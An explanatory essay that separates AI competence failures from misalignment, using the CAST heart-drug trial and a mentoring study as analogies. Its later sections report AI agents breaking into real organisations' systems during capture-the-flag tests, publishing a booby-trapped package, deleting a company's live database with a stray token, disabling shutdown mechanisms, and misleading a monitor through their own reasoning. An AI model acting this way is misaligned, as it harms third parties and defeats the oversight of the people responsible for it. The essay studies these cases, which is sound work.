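# How well-intentioned AI systems can still cause harm through competence failures

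## What intent and competence mean for an AI system

An AI system can do damage while trying to help the people it works for. Suppose a software company asks an AI agent (an AI system that can take actions through tools such as a command line) to clear old records out of a test system. The agent lists the databases, finds one called "orders_copy", assumes it is leftover test data and deletes it. But an engineer had connected the live shop to that database months earlier without renaming it, so the agent has erased real customers' orders.

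In this invented case, the company did not ask for the deletion, and it served no purpose of the agent's own. The agent held a false belief and acted on it without checking. That makes the deletion a competence failure, meaning one caused by a lack of knowledge, skill or judgment rather than by a wrong aim. Much AI safety research deals with a different danger, a capable system that pursues something its makers never wanted. The two call for different remedies, because work on the agent's motives would not have corrected its mistake about which database the shop was using.

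### Trying to do what someone wants

The usual distinction between intent and competence comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Many writers call the operator the principal, meaning the person or organisation whose wishes the system is there to serve. Christiano later used the narrower name "intent alignment" for the same property, for instance in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. An intent-aligned system is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds.

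Everything hangs on the word "trying". Christiano compares the AI system to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for H, and he lists four ways in which such an assistant can still fail:

- The assistant misunderstands an instruction, or is wrong about what H wants at that moment.
- The assistant does not know enough about the world to see that an action has a particular bad side effect (a change that was no part of the task's goal).
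- The assistant does not know enough about H's preferences to see that a side effect is bad.
- The assistant builds an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one.

More knowledge would make this person a better assistant but, on Christiano's definition, not a more aligned one, because they were already trying. The last item on his list differs from the others because it describes a competence failure that produces a system with the wrong aims.

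An example makes the definition more exact. A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the sentence "A is trying to do what H wants". Read *de dicto* (roughly, "as described"), the sentence is true, because A is aiming at whatever fits the description "what H wants". Read *de re* ("of the thing itself"), it is false, because A is not aiming at the particular thing H wants, which is oranges. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so the apple-buyer counts as aligned. So does the agent in the server room, as long as it was aiming at "whatever the company regards as disposable" and was only wrong about what that covered. Other researchers define alignment by what the system brings about, and they would describe both cases differently.

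An aligned system in this sense also tries to find out what H wants. Before buying, it should weigh how much the choice matters to H, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying a question would be. Christiano notes that it can also misjudge this and stay quiet when it should have asked.

### DeepMind's test of what the system knew

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction for a more practical purpose. It sorts AI risks into four areas by what drives the harm, since different drivers need different defences. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately asks for, as when a vengeful employee tells the agent to wipe the shop's orders. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, as when the agent recognises the live database and deletes it anyway because its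 training rewarded freeing disk space. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing that its outputs would lead to it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid but lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance. It sends too much current through the line and burns it out, and the power fails. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a shorter companion piece that calls mistakes "accidents", gives an example of misalignment in which an AI system whose user wants cinema tickets hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already occupy. Unlike the grid agent, this system presumably has all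 the facts it needs, but it uses a method that its user would never have accepted.

Shah and colleagues warn that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. They set mistakes aside for most of their paper because they think mistakes are less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm.

It is hard to define what an AI system "knows". One proposed answer is to distinguish between two kinds of reason for a harmful output. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, an assistant might joke about death without knowing that the user is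 at a funeral. Nothing inside the system could have revealed the funeral, so the joke is a mistake.

This deliberately wide notion of knowledge separates misalignment from honest mistakes slightly differently than Christiano's definition does. Shah and colleagues describe a stock-trading system that training rewards for making money and penalises only when it gets caught trading on inside information. Such a system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. Christiano allows that an aligned AI can make moral errors, so on his definition one could perhaps call the trader sincere and mistaken. The DeepMind researchers class it as misaligned because the cause lies in its training. On their test, harm counts as a mistake only if it depends on something the system could not have predicted, so sincerity is not enough.

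In the database case, if the agent saw only a misleading name, the deletion was a mistake by any standard. But the agent might instead have opened a settings file an hour earlier that listed "orders_copy" as the shop's live database. If a probe could still find a trace of this in the agent's internal activity, then the agent arguably "knew" in DeepMind's sense, even if the fact played no part in its written reasoning.

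### The steps from intent to outcome

To turn a good intention into a good result, an agent has to interpret its principal's wishes, understand the situation, predict the effects of its actions, choose under uncertainty, act, and then notice and correct its errors. Competence can fail at any of these steps, and the database case turns out differently depending on which step fails.

An agent can misread its principal's wishes, for example by taking "tidy" to mean "delete" when the principal meant "archive". The apple-buyer also fails in this way. Long tasks add another way to fail. Shah and colleagues point out that a system that splits a job into deeply nested subproblems may lose track of the goals and constraints behind them. If the main agent was told to leave the shop alone, a sub-agent told to free forty gigabytes may never receive that instruction.

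The agent in the opening case mistook live data for test data. This was an error in its world model, which is what an agent takes to be true about its situation and about what its actions will do. Such errors often occur because information never reaches the system. Shah and colleagues observe that doctors and nurses pass on much key information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make bad decisions about a patient whom everyone on the ward understands. In other cases, the system receives the information but cannot make sense of it. Their present-day example is an AI system that took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

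An agent can describe the present correctly and still fail to predict the effects of its actions. Suppose "orders_copy" really is test data, but the billing software reads a table of tax rates from it every night. The agent knows what the database is but does not foresee what removing it will do. In a more extreme example, Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that designs a new chemical compound whose destructive properties it did not anticipate.

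Choosing well under uncertainty depends more on judgment than on knowledge. Suppose an agent correctly estimates a 95 per cent chance that some data are disposable. Deleting them would save a little disk space, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that it would wipe out a company's orders. Asking the engineer on duty would take a minute. An agent that deletes the data without asking has chosen badly, even though its estimate was correct.

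An agent can also make a sound plan and carry it out wrongly. It may write a command with a wildcard that matches more files than it intended, or, when operating a computer through its screen, click the wrong item. Researchers call the second kind of error a grounding failure, in which the agent does not connect its plan to the right object on the screen.

Finally, the agent has to notice and correct errors. After the deletion, the shop starts returning errors. A competent agent would look into them, stop and tell someone, while a less competent one might report that the cleanup succeeded, or try to rebuild the database from memory and overwrite the backup that could have restored it.

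Because the steps depend on one another, failures are hard to locate afterwards. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test database may then plan and carry out the deletion flawlessly, so most of the record of its work shows skill. A later step can also catch an earlier error. If the agent had checked when someone last wrote to the database before deleting it, it would probably have noticed its mistake.

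### What "trying" and "knowing" can mean for a trained model

An agent that knew the data were live and did not care could have left the same list of commands. Telling the two agents apart requires establishing what each aimed to do and what it knew, but a trained model has no component in which its makers wrote down either. Training adjusts many numerical settings until the outputs score well. Christiano thinks it is an error to infer the model's aim from that score, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not generally try to maximise it. He calls his own definition "extremely imprecise" about what "trying" means, and finds "what H wants" even more troublesome. He also doubts that the question of alignment is meaningful for a system too weak to recognise or communicate with H. The field has not settled on a formal definition of intent either. *Towards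 Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt to find one "the road to hell" in their textbook on multiagent systems.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a workable definition of intention that doesn't require looking inside the system. An agent that brought about an outcome *o* by doing *a* intended *o* if some alternative *a′* would have served it equally well, had *o* been certain to follow from *a′* too. In practice, one guarantees the outcome in advance and checks whether the behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, that the user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 urged the user to call the emergency number. When the message added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin instead. It stopped urging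 the call once help was guaranteed, which is evidence that it gave the first answer in order to get the user help.

The same test distinguishes what a model aims to do from what it was trained to do. In the video game CoinRun, where the goal is to get a coin, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level because the coin was always there. When researchers placed a coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end, so it had never been aiming for the coin.

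The test gives the expected answer for the deleted database. The agent intended to remove the old records, because it would have had no reason to act if they were going to disappear anyway. It did not intend to lose the customers' orders, because it would still have had a test system to tidy if the orders were going to disappear anyway. But a lack of intent is not enough to make the loss an honest mistake. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob knew he would destroy the car, even though he did not intend to. An honest mistake is a harmful act by an intent-aligned system that did not know the act would be harmful or unwanted, so the agent must also have lacked that knowledge.

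Knowledge is the harder of the two to establish from outside. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives, but Ward and colleagues see two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the text as instructions for C-4 until the user named it, which would make the first translation an honest mistake. Or it may have recognised the text all along, and the explicit mention led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. GPT-4's two answers are consistent with either explanation. The test works only if the system understands the situation as the observer does, which is uncertain whenever the observer is trying to tell whether the system made a mistake.

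Another way to check whether a model understands the harm in a choice is to ask it. *ManagerBench* (2025) put language models in situations where one option served an operational goal but harmed people, and many models chose it. It also asked the same models to rate which option was more harmful, on a scale where 1 meant that the goal-serving option was much worse and 4 was neutral. People averaged 2.14, and eight model configurations ranged from 1.07 to 2.99. The models could therefore recognise the harm, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their choices. However, a model that identifies a harm when asked about it may not have considered it while working on something else.

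Other researchers judge intent from the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The graders in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) use this reasoning to decide whether an agent planned the harm or caused it by accident while pursuing a harmless goal. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applies the same idea to a scenario in which an AI system enters an override code that stops a rescue, and a person dies. The automated grader is instructed to class the act as harmful if the system understood what the code would do, but not if it thought the code would send help. The written reasoning is good evidence of intent only to the extent that it matches whatever actually produced the act.

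These diagnoses matter because a scheming model and a confused one need quite different fixes. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that has put a bug into the software that monitors it, which looks like sabotage but could be a mistake. Some alarming behaviour has turned out to be confusion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, even when instructed not to. This looked like self-preservation until Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced it to confusion. They also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, often took its test environments for puzzles that called for an unconventional solution, or for simulations without consequences. A model that took a real company's systems for such a simulation would be making much the same error as the agent that took live orders for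 test data.

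## Harm done by well-meaning people before AI

Doctors, social workers and governments did harm with good intentions long before anyone built an AI agent, and researchers have measured some of that harm carefully. In the best-studied cases, neither the people doing the harm nor most of the people they were trying to help could see it.

### Merton's five sources

In a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why people's deliberate actions so often have results they did not foresee. He pointed out that these results need not be bad, and he named five sources of them.

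Ignorance is the most obvious cause. In 1935, in a case Merton did not discuss, sugar scientists in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. They did not know that the toads would leave most of the beetles alone and poison native animals that tried to eat the toads. Merton did not think more research was always the answer, since people who tried to learn everything relevant before acting would have no time left to act. Another cause is error, where a person acts on a false belief. Merton blamed much of this on habit, because people assume that what worked before will work again. For example, a doctor might give a patient with a virus the antibiotic that cured last winter's patients.

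Merton used the phrase "imperious immediacy of interest" for cases where people want the direct result of an act so much that they do not consider its other effects. He took a benign example from Adam Smith, in which a merchant who seeks only his own profit enriches his country without meaning to. Basic values can have a similar effect, because someone who believes that duty requires an act may not ask about its consequences at all. Here Merton drew on Max Weber's account of ascetic Protestants, whose hard work and thrift made them rich and whose wealth then wore away their asceticism. Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts. Karl Marx forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer. According to Merton, the forecast encouraged workers to organise, and their unions then slowed the decline.

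Only ignorance and error are clearly competence failures. Focusing on the immediate result is arguably a failure of judgment. But a person who acts from duty may know the consequences and not care about them, and even an excellent forecaster can be wrong if people react to the forecast.

### Heart drugs that corrected the wrong thing

Merton's paper gives examples but no measurements. Medical researchers have measured the problem many times, and they call it iatrogenic harm, which is harm from treatment or help that was meant to benefit the person harmed.

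A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats. Doctors feared that these beats could turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. They also knew that patients with more extra beats were more likely to die (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The manufacturers estimated that by 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other for various rhythm problems.

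The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this reasoning in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, which began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes an unusual first step in which doctors gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. Only the responders went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them a drug or a placebo (an inactive substitute) without telling them or their doctors which. So the treatment had appeared to work for everyone in the main trial.

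On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the results so far and was surprised to find that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. *Final Report CAST Study* (Journal Watch, 1991) gives the final count, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is 8.3 per cent against 3.5 per cent, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of such a death at 3.6 times that of the placebo group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9).

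A doctor in ordinary practice could hardly have noticed that the drugs were raising the death rate. If she treated twenty such patients for ten months, then at the trial's rates she would expect one or two to die on the drugs and about one to die without them. Some patients die after a heart attack whatever their doctor does, so each death would seem to be caused by the disease, while the survivors' heart recordings would show that the extra beats had gone. Non-fatal complications would not have warned her either. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about equally common in both groups, but were more often fatal in patients on the drugs.

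The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker or easier to observe. They predicted death, but suppressing them did not prevent it. Maloney concluded that doctors should not take fewer extra beats on a heart recording as proof that a drug works.

"Honest mistake" describes the prescribing doctors much better than it describes the companies. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, and Maloney complained that advertisements in medical journals had played down this risk. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's interpretation of the episode as a case of massive sponsorship bias.

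### Mentors whose boys did no better, and perhaps worse

In the 1930s Richard Cabot, a physician and professor at Harvard, wanted to keep boys out of crime by giving each one a steady adult friend. The philosopher Geoff Sayre-McCord says in *When Helping Hurts*, a Freakonomics podcast episode, that Cabot was convinced this would work but had no evidence. So Cabot built a test into the programme, which became the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study.

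*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists matched 650 boys aged 5 to 13, from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities, into 325 pairs. They matched the boys on 142 characteristics, from physical health to their teachers' opinions of them. With a few exceptions, one boy in each pair was chosen at random to get help. From 1939, paid counsellors visited those boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camp and advised their parents. The other boys received no special services. Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and ended the programme in 1945.

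Two early follow-ups found no effect on crime. The criminologist Joan McCord then traced the men in middle age, and her *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) reported that the programme seemed to have had harmful side effects. Yet two-thirds of the mentored men who answered her questionnaire said it had helped them, for instance by keeping them out of trouble.

The study's results were less dramatic than its reputation suggests. Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, points out that equal numbers of men from each group had been convicted in court and equal numbers had died. But among men with a criminal record, 78 per cent of the mentored men had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67 per cent of the controls. Among those who had died, the mentored men had died six years earlier on average. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 29 per cent of the mentored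 men had white-collar or professional jobs, compared with 43 per cent of the controls.

Mentoring may not have caused all of this. When the staff reduced their caseload, they dropped mentored boys who were doing well, along with their matched partners, so the mentored boys who stayed may have been slightly worse off from the start. Gottfredson found only small differences between the remaining groups, but 19 of 20 background measures favoured the controls. Later data also failed to confirm the reported harm to life expectancy. Welsh and colleagues found that 231 of the mentored men and 215 of the controls had died by the end of 2017. Comparing matched pairs, they estimated the relative risk of death at 1.05 (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11), which is not a statistically significant difference. They could not check whether the difference in crime had lasted. This evidence makes it fairly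 clear that years of devoted help brought no measurable benefit, but less clear that the help did harm.

Nobody has established how it could have done harm. McCord at first suggested that the boys might have come to depend on assistance, or formed high expectations that adult life disappointed. She and two colleagues later looked at the summer camps, where boys with little supervision could win each other's approval by boasting about breaking rules. Boys who went more than once were more likely than their matched controls to turn out badly, by about ten to one. But the staff chose who went, and may have chosen boys already in difficulty. McCord also found that the harm was greater where the help was more frequent and lasted longer (Zane, 2016). This would be expected if the help itself caused the harm, but counsellors may have spent more time on the boys with the worst problems.

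### Why the helpers could not tell

A counsellor might see a boy he liked reach sixteen without serious trouble, but he could not see how the boy would have done without a counsellor. The project barred its social workers from working with boys in the control group (McCord, 2009), which kept the comparison clean but left the counsellors with nobody to compare their boys with. If a mentored boy was in court at seventeen, his counsellor could reasonably believe that without help he would have been there at fifteen. The men's own gratitude was no better as evidence, because they didn't know how they would have done without help either. The counsellors had also moved on decades before McCord found the differences.

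A control group supplies the missing comparison. When chance decides who gets help, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the help is the likely cause. This method works even when nobody understands the mechanism, so CAST's investigators could stop the drugs without knowing why the drugs were killing people.

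Gottfredson met the same problem in her own work on PATHE, a school programme in Charleston, South Carolina, in the early 1980s. Depending on the school, 62 to 94 per cent of teachers thought it had improved discipline. They may have been right about the part that tried to change each school as a whole, since delinquency fell in the participating high schools. But PATHE also gave counselling and tutoring to individual pupils at risk, and Gottfredson could compare them with a randomly assigned control group. In six of seven schools, problem behaviour was higher among the pupils who got help, although the only significant difference overall was in drug involvement. The same help seems to have improved schoolwork, which gave teachers good reason to think the programme was working. In the final year, 76 per cent of the targeted pupils graduated, against 42 per cent of the control group.

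### Medicine's defences and the opposite error

Medical researchers responded by looking for evidence beyond doctors' impressions of whether a treatment helped. Randomised trials became the standard test in the decades after 1948, when British researchers published a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. Researchers also adopted stopping rules, which set out in advance what interim results would end a trial early. In CAST, a board independent of both the investigators and the manufacturers monitored the interim data. Nine days after the board's review, the investigators learned that they had to stop the two drugs.

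The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, which had shown no significant excess of deaths. Maloney warned at the time that a difference might still appear with more patients and longer follow-up, and it did. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial too.

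Since 1962, US law has also required drug manufacturers to show that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, before they sell it. McCord (2003), in *Cures That Harm*, contrasted this with her own field. She described a British trade group's reprimand of the drug company Pfizer for promoting medicines for unapproved uses, and remarked that nothing of the kind could happen to people who run social programmes. But approval protects patients less when doctors prescribe a drug to people other than those the regulator had in mind. The US Food and Drug Administration approved encainide and flecainide for dangerous or troublesome heart rhythms, and doctors went on to use them against harmless extra beats as well.

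Caution can also cause deaths, because a rule that keeps harmful treatments from patients also delays useful ones. These deaths are even harder to see than those in CAST, since no treatment caused them. Doctors long avoided beta-blockers in heart failure because the drugs weaken the heartbeat and the patients' hearts were already weak. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* credits unexpected trial results with bringing the drugs into wide use.

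CAST may have led to some undertreatment. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended its result to kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied, and *Flecainide How and When* suggests that the drug may now be underused. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* makes a similar case for patients whose rhythm problem starts in the upper part of the heart. It cites a comparison of 236 such patients on flecainide with 154 patients from a research clinic, which found no significant difference in survival over six years. The comparison was not randomized, so it is much weaker evidence than CAST.

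### How far the comparison with AI holds

McCord compared social programmes with drugs. Neither she nor the other researchers extended the comparison to AI systems, and it holds only in part.

McCord's conclusion that careful planning and good intentions guarantee neither safety nor benefit is the lesson that best applies to AI. Cabot's counsellors were trying hard to help and would have passed any test of intent. Similarly, a developer who could prove that an AI system was intent-aligned would still not know whether its help was doing people any good. Users' approval would not settle the question either, since many of the mentored men were grateful. A chatbot might cheer lonely people up every evening but leave them lonelier after a year. Its users might rate it highly, and their mood at the end of each chat would be a surrogate endpoint, much like the extra heartbeats. To detect the harm,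 someone would have to compare the users with similar people who did not have the chatbot, as researchers have begun to do for AI medical advice.

People can detect other AI failures without a control group. If customers' orders disappear, for example, the failure is easy to notice because orders don't usually disappear on their own. The harm in the two trials was hard to see because heart patients sometimes die and boys sometimes commit crimes without any intervention.

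AI systems can act much faster than doctors and mentors. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so a safety board that acts within nine days would be far too late. But speed also lets developers test an agent on thousands of such tasks in an afternoon and count its mistakes. Fast testing doesn't help when outcomes take years to appear. For example, it would take decades to find out how an AI tutor's pupils fare as adults.

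Cabot's counsellors had different habits, and one man's bad advice reached only the boys he counselled. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a mistake that one copy makes is likely to recur wherever the circumstances are similar. In this respect a model is more like a drug than a doctor. But a model is easier to withdraw than a drug, at least while the developer runs it on its own computers. In 1989 doctors had to contact their patients one by one, whereas a developer can replace a faulty model for every user at once. The developer can also limit the damage beforehand by releasing the model to a small group first.

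Finally, engineers can sometimes replay what an agent did, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same moment, once with a drug and once without. If the engineers saved the starting state, they can change one detail, such as the name of the database, and run the agent again, repeating each version several times because a model's outputs vary. They could then find out whether the misleading name caused the deletion. But when a person has followed an AI system's advice, engineers cannot restore that person's earlier situation to find out what would have happened otherwise.

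## Acting on a false belief about the situation

In the summer of 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran replays of this kind on some of their own agents' mistakes. Several agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems, apparently believing the systems were part of an exercise. The findings explain a good deal about how an AI system comes to act on a false belief, but they also cast doubt on whether all of the agents really believed this.

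### Told there was no internet

The agents were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a piece of secret information, the "flag". AI companies use these tests to learn what an attacker could do with a model. An outside firm, Irregular, had built this set. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access.

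Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so three organisations were affected. By publication, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

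So the people in charge told each model something false that it had good reason to believe. Realistic detail was weak evidence against the statement, because the designers of these tests include such detail on purpose. A careful human contestant would probably have started with the same false belief. The three models differed in what they did once better evidence appeared.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a made-up company that shared its name with a real one. When it made no progress against the intended target, it searched for anything else under that name and found the real company's website. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

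Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most programmers install Python code. Early on it noticed that the site looked like the real internet, and it wrote that publishing there would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". One step later it dismissed this concern. It did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the sites' identities, and the clocks showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. In fact the authorities were genuine and the date was correct. The package stayed up for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and Mythos 5 used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. When automated security scanners began installing the package, Mythos 5 mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise.

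An unreleased research model behaved best. When its target machine shut down automatically partway through the test, the model searched for the target elsewhere. It ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of bounds and stopped.

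Anthropic initially called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought the models' belief that they were in a simulation was "arguably" reasonable. But it also wrote that, whatever Mythos 5 believed, the lengths it went to in publishing the package fell short of how a model should behave. At one point the model tried to find money for a phone number so that it could open an account, and by then a person taking the test would surely have wondered whether it was still a test.

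### How the belief survived the evidence

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) took back much of the July account. A wider search had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. The company also conceded that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, since its main evidence was what they had written. It now diagnosed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

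A model can keep a belief despite any amount of contrary evidence, without making an obvious mistake at any one step. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, then finds a series of independent clues, each twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Each clue halves the odds, so after seven clues the real internet is slightly more likely. But if the model assumes that a good enough simulation would contain all the same clues, it will treat each clue as equally likely either way, and the odds will stay at 99 to 1 however many it finds. Mythos 5 reasoned much like this when, after finding a number of real websites, it concluded that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

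To find out whether Mythos 5 could have interpreted the clues correctly, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1 per cent of its actions. Part of this gap arose because nobody had told the copies that there was no internet, and because the researchers asked them directly whether the output came from real systems, a question Mythos 5 was free to ignore while it worked.

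Mythos 5 became less likely to say that its actions might affect real systems, even as it collected evidence that the internet it was using was real. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model about this. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, as many as 88 per cent of its answers said that its actions might affect real systems. The figure had dropped to about 15 per cent by action 250, out of nearly 1,900, and was close to zero when the package went out. If the model's belief had followed the evidence, the figure should have risen.

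When the model was pressed on its doubts, it often dropped them. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. Asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. In 56 per cent of the cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, it responded to that challenge by declaring that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in 7 per cent of them.

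The replays only partly support the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nothing was real. When the researchers strengthened the signs of a real internet just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45 per cent. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet reduced use of the original route to zero, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of replays. Because other people's systems were at risk, Mythos 5 needed proof that the target was simulated before it started, but in effect it went ahead unless it had proof that the target was real.

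Momentum also seems to have contributed. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. When three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped at once in 40 per cent.

The research model's false belief explained more of its conduct. When the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it backed off every time, and when they inserted a statement that the internet was simulated, it never did. But the model had been biased in how it read the evidence for that belief. A separate copy judged that 66 per cent of the evidence from the model's experiments pointed towards the real internet, while the model itself had judged that only 31 per cent did. When the researchers replayed its deliberation, it reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time. It also rarely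 repeated its decision to stop, the most reassuring detail in the July account. When replayed from the moment it saw the real company's name, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases.

Yet when the instructions in another replay allowed it to end a broken test without penalty, it abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to end its test after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working. It tried seven more times over the rest of the run, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's machine that it mistook for part of the exercise.

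Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but was wrong about having permission. It said the company was real in 89 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions and claimed to have permission in 75 per cent. Extra evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate at which it engaged the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was harmless browsing. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Unprompted, the model questioned in its reasoning who owned the system or who had authorised the attack in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

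Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the bias, but training plausibly contributes to it. Models do much of their training in simulated settings, where "this is only a simulation" is usually true, so they may default to that belief when unsure. Anthropic found cases in training where Mythos 5 used this belief to justify reckless or dishonest acts, including paying for a ticket with a colleague's card.

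A false belief in a model's written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only around 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

Mythos 5's behavior is hard to call an honest mistake because, at about the time it chose its plan, the model acknowledged that real harm was possible. Readings of its internal activity gave weak hints that it also had doubts it did not write down, but the tools used for those readings can produce false details. The research model is a better example of an honest mistake, though this becomes less clear when one considers why it weighed the evidence as it did.

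### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The coding agent at PocketOS had far less time to form a false belief. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how the agent erased the company's live database on a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such reports, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

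The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one command, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the live data.

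According to Crane, the backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars from firms that had no record of them. He spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

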